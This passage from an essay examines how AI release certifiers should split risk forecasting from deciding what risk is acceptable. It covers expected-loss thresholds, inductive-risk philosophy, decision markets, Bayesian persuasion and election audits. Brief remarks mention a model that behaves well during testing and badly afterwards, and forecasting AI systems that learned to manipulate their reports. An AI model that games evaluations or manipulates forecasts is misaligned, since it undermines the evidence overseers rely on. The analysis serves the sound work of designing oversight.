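| 2% | −$2.04 billion | −$6.04 billion |

If the forecast is 0.7 per cent, one of the two certifiers should approve the system and the other should refuse it, even though both accept the forecast and neither has made an arithmetic error.

Whether both can be right depends on why their losses differ. A loss combines the amount of harm with the weight the certifier puts on it. US transport officials value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so a loss of $200 billion corresponds to about 15,000 deaths. If the stricter certifier expects 30,000 deaths, the disagreement is about facts, and experts should help settle it. If both expect 15,000 and the stricter one thinks each death matters twice as much, no expert can say who is right. Experts should therefore forecast the size of the harms and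 benefits as well as their probability.

Both certifiers should refuse if the probability is the evaluator's 2 per cent. But with a loss of $200 billion, release at that probability becomes worthwhile once the benefits exceed about $4.1 billion.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Suppose the developer would collect the whole $2 billion but can lose only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its own threshold would be 2/22, or about 9 per cent, nine times the threshold for society as a whole. So even an honest developer with excellent forecasts would have the wrong threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) includes who bears the harm among the factors that should affect a threshold, along with irreversibility and uncertainty.

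Holding the model back may still leave some risk, for example if a rival is about to release a similar one. If the chance of catastrophe without this model is *q*, release is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than (*p* − *q*)*L*. With *p* at 2 per cent, *q* at 1.9 per cent and the original values, the expected benefit is $1.96 billion and the added expected loss is $200 million, so release is clearly worthwhile. But the rival's model would probably supply most of the benefits too. If this model adds only a tenth of them, its expected benefit falls to $196 million, and holding it back is very slightly better. The reasoning is also uncomfortable because if every certifier applies it to everyone else's models, they all approve.

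*L* is larger when a release cannot be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and strangers have copied them, nobody can recall the model, even if the certifier revokes its certificate. If the developer only sells access through its own servers, the certifier can order it to shut the model down at the first sign of trouble. The chance that somebody starts to misuse the model might be the same in both cases, but the expected damage would be greater if the weights were published.

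Uncertainty about *p* does not change the formula's result. One evaluator may be sure that the risk is 0.7 per cent, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.3 per cent. Both should report 0.7 per cent, and a certifier who uses the formula will treat their reports alike. Many people would be more careful with the unsure evaluator's model. For cases in which nobody can justify a probability, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule would forbid any release that could possibly end in catastrophe, whatever the benefits. Jeffrey called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", but granted that it is sometimes wise and that he could not explain when.

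The certifier also has a reason to wait when the evaluator is unsure. Suppose that the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.3 per cent, that six more weeks of tests would show which, and that the loss is $200 billion. Releasing now has an expected gain of $586 million. After the tests, the certifier would release the model only if the risk was 0.1 per cent, for an expected gain of $1,798 million. Since the chance of that result is one half, the expected gain from waiting is $899 million. Waiting is therefore worth $313 million more than releasing now, minus whatever the delay costs. Jeffrey pointed out that a skater can't arrange to fall in only part of the way, but a developer can stage a release, starting with a thousand users, to learn more about the risk.

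### When should the evaluator stop testing?

Suppose the evaluator has asked the model 50 times to complete a task that an attacker would need help with, and the model has failed every time. Another week would allow 250 more attempts. If the evaluator can decide whether to stop without considering how bad a mistake would be, the third premise stands.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't separate judging hypotheses from judging acceptable risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's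 physicists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had considered that level of certainty sufficient.

A model that fails a task 50 times in a row may still be able to do it. If its true success rate were 5.8 per cent, it would fail all 50 attempts about one time in twenty. An evaluator who can tolerate that rate of error may conclude that the success rate is below 5.8 per cent, while one who insists on an error rate of one in a hundred can only conclude that it is below 8.8 per cent. Even at the looser error rate, an evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row to conclude that the success rate is below 1 per cent. On Rudner's view, an evaluator who stops at 50 and declares the model incapable has judged that a mistake would be tolerable, which is reasonable if the task is writing convincing spam but reckless if it is growing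 a dangerous virus.

Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If the scientist demands enough evidence to protect children, the vet has to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys, but a lower standard puts children in danger. The scientist should instead give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccination is worth 1 to either patient, that infecting a child is a loss of 1,000, and that infecting a monkey is a loss of 50. The doctor should then vaccinate only if the chance of live virus is below about 0.1 per cent, and the vet only if it is below about 2 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance, the vet should go ahead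 and the doctor shouldn't.

On this view, the evaluator never has to declare the model incapable. It can report a probability after 50 attempts and let the certifier decide whether to ask for more. This is good advice for large decisions about testing. The six extra weeks of tests were worth $313 million to the certifier who put the loss at $200 billion. They are worth $799 million to the stricter certifier, who would otherwise refuse to release the model, because they might show that it is safe enough. If the delay costs $500 million, the stricter certifier should wait for the tests and the other should release now. An evaluator who decides alone when to stop testing is therefore choosing between the two certifiers' standards, perhaps without noticing.

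Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's answer. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, and so has judged the evidence for that figure strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. Someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without accepting a hypothesis about how confident they are.

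That seems right about belief, but an evaluator has to write down a number. If it starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, then after 50 failures in 50 attempts it should put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1 in 52. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent, leads to 1 in 102. The evaluator can't tell from the 50 attempts which assumption was correct. Jeffrey knew about this difficulty and noted that Rudolf Carnap, whose theory of probability was the leading one of its kind, regarded a similar choice as a practical decision. Jeffrey admitted that such problems might be fatal to his own view, but he didn't think they could rescue Rudner's.

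The Brier score gives Jeffrey some support, since an evaluator gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, whether the risk is spam or a pandemic. But an evaluator who believes 2 per cent and reports 4 per cent to be cautious worsens its expected score by only 0.0004, and it may have other incentives to misreport the probability.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), shifted attention to choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists also take this risk when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Unless the experiment itself improves,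 a stricter test of statistical significance reduces false alarms only by missing more real harm, and a laxer test does the reverse. A false alarm can lead to needless regulation, and a missed harm can leave the public exposed, so a scientist who deliberately chooses how strict to make the test has to weigh those outcomes. Douglas does not let scientists treat their values as evidence, for example by concluding that dioxins are safe because they want them to be.

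An AI evaluator makes many choices like these within its 50 attempts, such as whether an answer with one wrong step counts as a failure and whether to retrain the model so that it stops refusing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that the effort required depends on the threat. For misuse by criminals, testers may be able to justify stopping once they have got as much out of the model as criminals could. For the danger that a model causes harm on its own initiative, they have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and the paper says it is unclear how anyone could currently show that they had. Fifty failures might be enough to assess the first threat and nearly worthless for the second, and a certifier who receives only the final percentage can't tell whether the testing was sufficient.

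Jeffrey's division of labour doesn't cover these choices, and Douglas is right that somebody has to make them with the consequences in mind. She concludes that scientists should, because they, like everyone else, are responsible for foreseeable mistakes, and because public officials never see many of the risks scientists take during their research.

Betz accepts that scientists who must give plain answers under uncertainty have to make such judgements, but he denies that they must give plain answers. They can instead report a range, repeat the analysis under different assumptions, or make a finding conditional. The evaluator could write that the model failed all 50 attempts with the listed methods, and that its success rate is below 5.8 per cent if an error rate of one in twenty is acceptable, or below 8.8 per cent if it must be no higher than one in a hundred. The certifier can then choose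 the error rate.

Betz's example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, gives its report authors. It lists six states of knowledge, from barely understanding a process to being able to give a full probability distribution for it, and advises authors to word their findings accordingly. Douglas had objected in a 2009 book that somebody must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which anyone can assert without relying on a moral view.

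This works better for writing up the tests than for deciding when to stop them, because an evaluator who candidly reports 50 attempts still had to choose 50 over 300. Heavy hedging can also leave the certifier with little to use. If the certifier's threshold is 1 per cent, a report that the annual risk is between 0 and 6 per cent doesn't show whether the system meets it. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), defends Rudner's conclusion on similar practical grounds. She argues that advisers make value judgements when they put their findings into a form that policymakers can use. For example, an evaluator has to pick a single number if the certifier's form has space for only one probability.

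Philosophers of science have mostly moved towards Douglas's side. Dressel (2022) writes that the ideal of value-free science has lost support dramatically, though Matthew Brown cautions that the consensus is incomplete. The case for dividing probability from acceptable risk can survive this if its third premise is weakened to let evaluators make some value judgements, as long as the accountable body makes, or can at least see, the ones that could change the decision. Before testing starts, the certifier can specify the threats, the tolerable error rate and the losses from delay. The evaluator can then publish its remaining choices so that others can redo the analysis. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations for outside experts to review.

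### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators have used a version of this division since 1983, when the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report calls the experts' job "risk assessment" and divides it into four steps. In the first three, assessors ask whether a substance can cause a given harm, how the harm increases with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to. In the fourth, they combine the answers into an estimate of the risk. "Risk management" is choosing what to do about the risk, given the costs, the law and public values. The report recommended that agencies keep the two jobs clearly distinct, but advised against moving risk assessment into separate organisations.

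The committee also recognised that assessors have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions, such as how to convert a dose that causes cancer in mice into an equivalent dose for people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to assume that doses were equally dangerous if they were equal per unit of body surface, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compared them per kilogram of body weight. A person weighs about 2,300 times as much as a mouse, and the two methods differ by roughly the cube root of that ratio, so the EPA would estimate a risk about 13 times as high as the FDA would from the same mouse study. A difference that large would reduce the AI evaluator's 2 per cent to 0.15 per cent, and both certifiers would release the model.

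The committee proposed that agencies settle such assumptions in published guidelines, so that assessors wouldn't choose them afresh for each chemical. Three later reports from the council brought the two jobs closer together. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) asked the EPA to explain its default assumptions and to say what evidence would justify departing from them. *Understanding Risk* (1996) called for officials and affected people to help frame the questions before the analysis began and to stay involved throughout. *Science and Decisions* (2009) advised agencies to start from the options they were choosing between and to do the analysis that the choice required, without letting managers dictate the results. Before making the first of its 50 attempts, an AI evaluator following the 2009 advice would ask what the certifier needed to know.

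Some critics think the division still misleads people. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) accuses scientists and policymakers of pretending that they can keep all thought about consequences on the risk-management side. It also points out that interested parties with enough money can nearly always find a qualified expert to argue for a different method or for more data. A developer that disliked the 2 per cent forecast could do the same, and a dispute about acceptable risk would then look like a dispute about method. Agreeing on the methods before anyone knows the result makes this harder but can't prevent it.

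### Thresholds for AI models

Koessler and colleagues made an early and careful case for applying risk thresholds to AI. Most developers use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. A risk threshold might instead limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Such a threshold applies to the increase in risk, *p* − *q*, so it accounts for what would happen without the model.

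They recommended that companies define risk thresholds and use them to choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. They wanted risk estimates to inform release decisions but not determine them. They considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

Relying on capability thresholds is sensible while nobody can estimate the risks well, but it mixes estimating a risk with deciding how much risk is acceptable. A company that requires extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a pathogen has judged both how likely that ability is to cause a disaster and what probability of disaster is acceptable. Unless the company publishes the risk threshold behind the rule, outsiders can't tell which judgement they disagree with. The developers also make both judgements themselves. According to the Frontier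 Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry publication, every company safety framework has predefined thresholds for when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. The stated aim is to keep risks "within tolerable levels", but the people exposed to those risks had no vote on which levels are tolerable.

Regulators can't simply borrow a number from another industry. An OECD website post about the 2025 AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gives the US aviation standard of no more than one failure per billion flight-hours that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely. Summit participants thought similar limits would be difficult to set for AI. Aircraft engineers can measure how often parts fail and combine the rates, but AI evaluators have no comparable count of catastrophes or the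 steps that lead to them. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 166 experts for their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam et al., 2026) separates evidence about an AI system from the authority to use it, without relying on a risk threshold. The paper mainly argues against the idea that nobody should deploy a system in a sensitive field until experts can explain its inner workings. It points out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains work, because exams, monitoring, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence provide other protection. Evidence about how a system solves a task therefore can't establish by itself that anyone should be allowed to use it.

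Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for deployment: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. The rule is demanding, because failing one condition blocks deployment however well the system does on the others. They cite a review that found only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices had documents containing a prospective study of performance after release.

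Meeting all six conditions "permits consideration rather than compels deployment". Named institutions still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas a county election board is required to certify the results.

Konrad and colleagues would also authorise each use of a model separately. The same model might be acceptable for drafting routine text but not for diagnosing patients without supervision, just as Jeffrey's vaccine might be good enough for monkeys but not for children. Separate authorisation suits harms that arise within the authorised use, such as a missed diagnosis. It helps less with the catastrophe in the evaluator's forecast, because someone who wants to build a weapon won't stay within the permitted uses. A developer could meet all six conditions with a model that carried a 2 per cent annual risk of catastrophe, and the institution in charge would still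 need to know whether 2 per cent was too much.

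## What happens to forecasts when a decision depends on them

Suppose the certifier settles that question with a public rule. It will allow the release of any model whose forecast risk of catastrophe in the first year after release is under 5 per cent, and refuse all others. The evaluator now knows which decision each forecast will lead to. If it reports 6 per cent, the certifier refuses release, and nobody learns whether 6 per cent was a good forecast, because it was a forecast of what would happen after release.

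Every weather forecast can be scored, because the prediction doesn't affect whether it rains. But an evaluator whose forecasts decide which models go on sale builds a record only on the models it cleared. If a reported risk of 20 per cent is enough to block a model, and the evaluator greatly exaggerates whenever it reports that figure, the error will never appear in its record.

### How a threshold can reward dishonesty

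The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters are scored whatever they report. Suppose instead that the evaluator is scored only after a release, and receives a penalty equal to its score. An evaluator that believes the risk is 4 per cent and reports that figure expects a penalty of 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. If it reports 6 per cent, the certifier refuses the release and the penalty is zero, so the evaluator does best by blocking a model that it believes meets the standard.

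Paying the evaluator creates the opposite temptation, which is to understate the risk. If the evaluator earns 1 minus its Brier score after a release and nothing after a refusal, then one that believes the risk is 6 per cent earns nothing by reporting that figure. If it reports just under 5 per cent, the certifier allows the release, the expected Brier score is 0.01² + 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.057, and the evaluator expects to earn about 0.94. The two schemes would reward the same reports in ordinary forecasting, but they don't here because the report affects whether the release happens.

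Few evaluators are rewarded according to their Brier scores, but they can face similar pressures. An evaluator that fears blame for a catastrophe has a reason to overstate the risk, because nobody can blame it for a disaster if the system is never deployed. Hoping for the developer's next contract gives an evaluator a reason to understate the risk.

In theory, a flat fee for refusals removes both temptations. Under the 5 per cent rule, the right fee is 0.9525, which is what an evaluator who put the risk at exactly 5 per cent would expect to earn from a release.

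| Expected pay | Believes 4%, reports 4% | Believes 4%, reports 6% | Believes 6%, reports 6% | Believes 6%, reports just under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty after release, nothing after refusal | −0.038 | 0 | 0 | −0.057 |
| 1 minus Brier score after release, nothing after refusal | 0.962 | 0 | 0 | 0.943 |
| 1 minus Brier score after release, 0.9525 after refusal | 0.962 | 0.9525 | 0.9525 | 0.943 |

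With the fee, the evaluator earns the most by reporting honestly in both cases, but only by about 0.01, which a modest outside interest could outweigh. It earns the same for reporting 6 per cent as for reporting 60, so it has no reason to be accurate above the threshold. It could also skip the tests, report 6 per cent for every model and collect 0.9525 each time, when even a perfect forecaster could earn at most 1.

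### Decision markets

A prediction market lets people bet on an event, and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a separate prediction market for each option a decision maker is considering. The decision maker chooses the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the rest.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that this arrangement gives forecasters a reason to lie. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats their simplest example with a Brier score instead of a logarithmic one, and the result is the same. One option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster steers the decision maker to the first option and expects a score of 0.25. If the forecaster claims the first option has only a 20 per cent chance of success,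 the decision maker takes the second, and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.1875 because the second option's failure is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, a decision maker who always picks the option with the best forecast can't rely on a single forecaster to be honest. The flat fee avoids this result only because it treats refusal as a special case and depends on the certifier's threshold.

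Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that uses a prediction market to choose between investing in solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader says so, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because the market already had the right figure for wind. So the trader claims that wind is hopeless. The company then picks solar, and the trader collects a reward for correcting the solar forecast. The company has a one-third chance of profit when it could have had two-fifths.

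Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can guarantee honest reports only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the decision maker will never take, they both expect the same score from any given report, so the scoring can't induce each to report a different belief.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, the decision maker can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by dividing each score by the probability of choosing the option that was taken. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will study for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

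For a certifier, this means sometimes releasing a model it has judged too dangerous. Suppose it gives each refused model a 1 per cent chance of release. With the values used earlier, a benefit of $2 billion and a loss of $200 billion, releasing a model with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe has an expected net loss of $38.4 billion. The lottery that keeps the forecasters honest therefore costs an expected $384 million for each such model.

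If the chance of deploying a refused model were cut to one in a million, the expected cost would fall to $38,400. But the certifier would have to multiply the evaluator's score by a million whenever the lottery selected a refused model for deployment. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, point out that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision maker to large losses in the worst case. Forecasters would also have to believe that the certifier would follow through on the lottery. Chen and colleagues call a promise to risk options known to be bad "possibly noncredible", and such a promise seems even less credible from a public official who would have to explain the lottery after a catastrophe.

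Without a lottery, even an honest conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and everyone expects the certifier to find out which before deciding. The certifier will then release the model only if it is harmless, so the correct forecast of catastrophe "if the model is released" is zero. If the certifier relied on that forecast, skipped its own tests and released the model, the risk of catastrophe would be 5 per cent.

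Decision makers have shown little interest in conditional forecasts. Asterisk (2026) reports that Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, experimented with conditional markets on the effects of policies, but the intended users didn't adopt the forecasts. The article's author used to be Metaculus's chief technology officer and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts. He therefore has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of markets, but he is also admitting that his former employer's work had little effect on institutions.

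### Partial remedies

One remedy is to score forecasters on something the certifier will observe whatever it decides. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simplest version, the decision maker has some private evidence about the options and asks forecasters to predict what that evidence shows. The forecasters' scores don't depend on which option it takes, so it can always take the best one.

Suppose half of all models are safe, and that any single test is favourable for two-thirds of safe models and one-third of unsafe ones. The certifier runs one test in secret. An evaluator runs another, gets a favourable result and now puts the probability that the model is safe at two-thirds. It should therefore expect the certifier's test to be favourable with probability ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓, or 5/9, which is about 56 per cent. If the evaluator reports that figure, the certifier can work out that the evaluator puts the probability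 of safety at two-thirds. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, software agents that learned under this scheme did about as well as a statistician who had all their evidence.

The scheme fails if the forecasters find out the secret result or collude with whoever holds it. It also rewards them only for predicting the test result. If a model behaves well during testing and badly afterwards, a forecaster can get a perfect score without knowing anything about the danger.

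An evaluator could also forecast minor incidents, or what happens when another country allows a model that this one refused, though skill at those forecasts may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. The events must happen often enough to tell good forecasters from bad ones, and even national elections may be too infrequent for that. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that society "simply lacks sufficient data" to evaluate forecasts of presidential elections empirically.

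Hudson proposes making forecasters compete. With two forecasters, each earns its own score minus the other's, so neither gains by steering the certifier towards an option that is easier to predict. Suppose both believe that a model's risk is 4 per cent, and the certifier acts on the lower of their two reports. If both report 6 per cent, the certifier refuses release and both earn zero. Either could do better by reporting 4 per cent instead. The certifier would then allow the release, and the forecaster that switched would expect to outscore its rival by 0.02², or 0.0004. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, both are honest about the best option.

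A safety certifier wouldn't want to act on the more optimistic of two forecasts. With exactly two forecasters, it can use their average instead, under fairly mild assumptions about its preferences. The method also assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which is harder to meet because no AI evaluator knows them. If the forecasters agreed to exaggerate together, neither would lose anything by it. Hudson designed the method mainly for AI systems that make forecasts. In small experiments, training on the competitive score reduced manipulation that the systems had already learned.

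The certifier could also ask for a recommendation instead of probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest giving one expert a share of the decision maker's gains and losses. If a release is worth $2 billion without a catastrophe and costs $38 billion with one, the break-even risk is 2/40, or 5 per cent. An evaluator with a one-millionth share gains $2,000 or loses $38,000. At a 4 per cent risk it expects to gain $400 from release, and at 6 per cent it expects to lose $400, so it wants the same decision as the certifier. For this to work, the certifier must put a price on catastrophe and find an evaluator that could still pay after one. The certifier also receives only a yes or a no, so estimating the risk is no longer separate from deciding how much risk is acceptable.

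### Letting the applicant design the test

In the next example, everyone reports honestly, but the certifier still approves many dangerous systems. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the example with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report everything the investigation finds.

In AI certification, the developer takes the prosecutor's place and the certifier takes the judge's. Suppose 30 of every 100 systems are safe, and nobody can tell which without a test. The certifier approves a system if it is at least 50 per cent confident that the system is safe. It would approve none of the 100 without a test, and the 30 safe ones with a perfect test.

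The developer does better with a test that passes every safe system and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Then 30 safe and 30 unsafe systems pass, and 40 unsafe systems fail. A system that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, so the certifier approves all 60. This is reasonable even though the certifier knows how the test works and why the developer chose it.

If the certifier counts every correct decision equally, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, it gains nothing from this test, and the developer gets all the value of the information. The certifier would be right about 70 of the 100 systems if it refused them all. It is also right about 70 when it uses the test, with 30 correct approvals and 40 correct refusals.

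Adding a second test may not help. Suppose the certifier runs its own test, which catches half the unsafe systems that reach it and never fails a safe one. A developer that knows this in advance can loosen the first test so that 60 unsafe systems pass it. The certifier catches 30 of them, and 60 systems still get approved, half of them unsafe. With these numbers, the certifier's test makes a difference only if it catches more than four-sevenths of unsafe systems.

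A stricter standard greatly reduces the number of unsafe systems approved. If the certifier requires confidence *t* that a system is safe, the developer can get at most 0.3/*t* of its systems approved. At 95 per cent confidence, that is 31.6 systems in 100, of which only 1.6 are unsafe. But the certifier must commit to the standard before the developer designs the test, and stick to it afterwards, even when a system with a 60 per cent chance of being safe looks worth approving.

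Developers cannot tune a test as finely as in the example, but they do choose which evaluations to run and how hard to push the model. Unless they have to report every result, they can also drop the unfavourable ones, which the example does not allow. A certifier that specifies the tests itself removes this advantage.

### Who should control research and approval

Kamenica and Gentzkow's developer pays nothing for tests, but real testing takes money and time. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) accounts for both. In its model, an applicant pays for research, everyone sees the results as they arrive, and an evaluator, who does the certifier's job, decides whether to approve the product. The applicant wants approval whether the product is good or bad, while the certifier gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

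They compare three arrangements, with the history of American drug regulation as a guide:

| Arrangement | What the certifier can do | Rough historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant control | Accept or reject a single request, without asking for more research | Before 1938, when companies decided when to start selling a drug |
| No commitment | Hold out for more evidence at any time | After the 1938 drug law, which followed about 106 deaths from a medicine containing a toxic solvent |
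| Certifier commitment | Announce a fixed standard before research starts | After the 1962 law, which followed the thalidomide birth defects |

When the applicant controls the research, it stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the certifier to say yes. If research is free and delay does no harm, the result is the same as in the prosecutor's test, where every good product is approved along with too many bad ones. Under the same conditions, a certifier that can commit to a standard gets the ideal result, because the applicant keeps testing until the truth is clear.

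When research is expensive, a certifier asks for too much evidence because someone else pays for it, and the applicant abandons some good products early. This problem is worst when the certifier can't commit to a standard in advance. A certifier that can commit will choose a more lenient standard to keep the applicant working, and Henry and Ottaviani find that this leaves both sides better off than no commitment.

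Research costs largely reverse the ranking of the other two arrangements. When research is expensive enough, applicant control is best for society, counting the applicant's and the certifier's gains together. Applicants still abandon too many good products, but fewer than they would under a certifier with more power, and the good products that are approved reach people earlier. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, giving authority to the better-informed party made that party work harder to gather information.

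This result supports letting AI developers certify themselves less than it may seem to. Even under applicant control, the certifier can still refuse approval, and the applicant can't hide bad results. The calculation is also right for society only if the certifier's losses include the harm to everyone else. Whether AI testing is expensive enough for the result to apply depends mostly on the cost of delay. In the earlier example, six more weeks of tests were probably worth far more than they would cost to run, but the delay would have cost $500 million, which made the tests not worthwhile for one certifier.

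The strongest lesson for AI is that certifiers should fix the standard in advance, which helps both sides in the model whatever the research costs. It is less clear how rigid the standard should be. Henry and Ottaviani cite a closely related 2017 paper by Andrew McClellan, who found that a certifier's best policy is to start with a high standard and lower it if the evidence turns bad, so that the applicant doesn't give up. A certifier would struggle to defend that policy to the public if the product might cause a catastrophe.

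### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts even when no certifier acts on it. Hudson gives the example of inflation, which predictions affect by changing how consumers behave. Researchers call this performative prediction. Elections are a good place to look for it, because voters see forecasts before they decide whether to vote.

According to a standard theory, a person votes if *P* × *B* + *D* is greater than *C*. *P* is the voter's estimate of their chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit if their preferred candidate wins, *D* is their sense of civic duty, and *C* is the burden of voting. A forecast that makes the race look settled lowers *P*, so some people stay at home.

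Probabilities can make a close race look settled. If polls put a candidate on 52 per cent of the vote, with a margin of error of six points either way, the candidate's chance of winning is about 74 per cent, which sounds far more decisive than 52. In 2016 forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of becoming president, as the political scientist Solomon Messing recalled in the publication Good Authority.

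*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments that tested the effect. In the first, 4,151 members of a national survey panel saw either a candidate's chance of winning or the candidate's expected share of the vote with a margin of error. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win. About one in ten mistook the chance of winning for a share of the vote, and so read an 85 per cent chance as a forecast of a landslide.

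The second experiment was a game that simulated elections. Participants voted less as the forecast moved away from 50–50 in either direction, while forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect.

A game is very different from a national election, and the evidence from real voting is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. But exit polls are much more conclusive than a forecast made weeks earlier. In American field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close affected turnout, but postcards had no measurable effect, perhaps because few people read them. Forecasts probably discourage some voters, but nobody knows whether they have ever changed the result of an election.

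Even a mistaken forecast can have effects. On election night in 2018, a fault in the live forecast by the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives, which they lost. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on a betting market then also rose above 50 per cent, and that yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts blamed the forecast, since little else was happening at that hour.

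People who bet on an outcome may change it on purpose. *What are prediction markets?* describes how the basketball player Jontay Porter left a game early, claiming an injury, so that he and his associates would win their bets on his poor performance. Evaluators' staff should not be able to bet on incidents involving the models they test.

A forecast of harm from an AI model could prevent the harm. If an evaluator publishes a 6 per cent risk and the developer responds with safeguards that cut it to 1 per cent, a year without harm will make the evaluator look alarmist. The evaluator can avoid this by forecasting 6 per cent "if the developer releases the model with its present safeguards". But once the developer improves the safeguards, the condition no longer holds and the forecast goes untested, as it would after a refusal. An evaluator's public record should list such forecasts as untested,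 because counting them as false alarms would penalise the evaluator for a warning that led the developer to reduce the risk.

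## How strong the evidence from independent evaluators is

Even an evaluator with no reason to bias its results can report only what its methods can detect. A certifier would receive some mix of test results, forecasts and written arguments that the model is safe. Election auditors, by comparison, can go back to the ballots and calculate how many they need to check.

### Checking an election with 311 ballots

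In a risk-limiting audit, officials check randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the declared winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the original result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) says the law should ideally set this limit, so that auditors can't adjust how closely they examine a particular race.

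In a comparison audit, auditors read a ballot by hand and compare it with the machine's record. Suppose voters cast 100,000 ballots and the winner leads by 2,000 votes. The diluted margin is the lead divided by the number of ballots, here 2 per cent. One misread ballot can inflate the lead by at most two votes, when the machine records a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner. So if the declared winner didn't win, the machines must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1 per cent. In that case, the chance that a random sample of 299 ballots includes none of the misread ones is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5 per cent.

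Auditors usually check slightly more than that. With the method that Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark published in 2012, an audit that finds no discrepancies can stop after about

2γ ln(1/α) / μ

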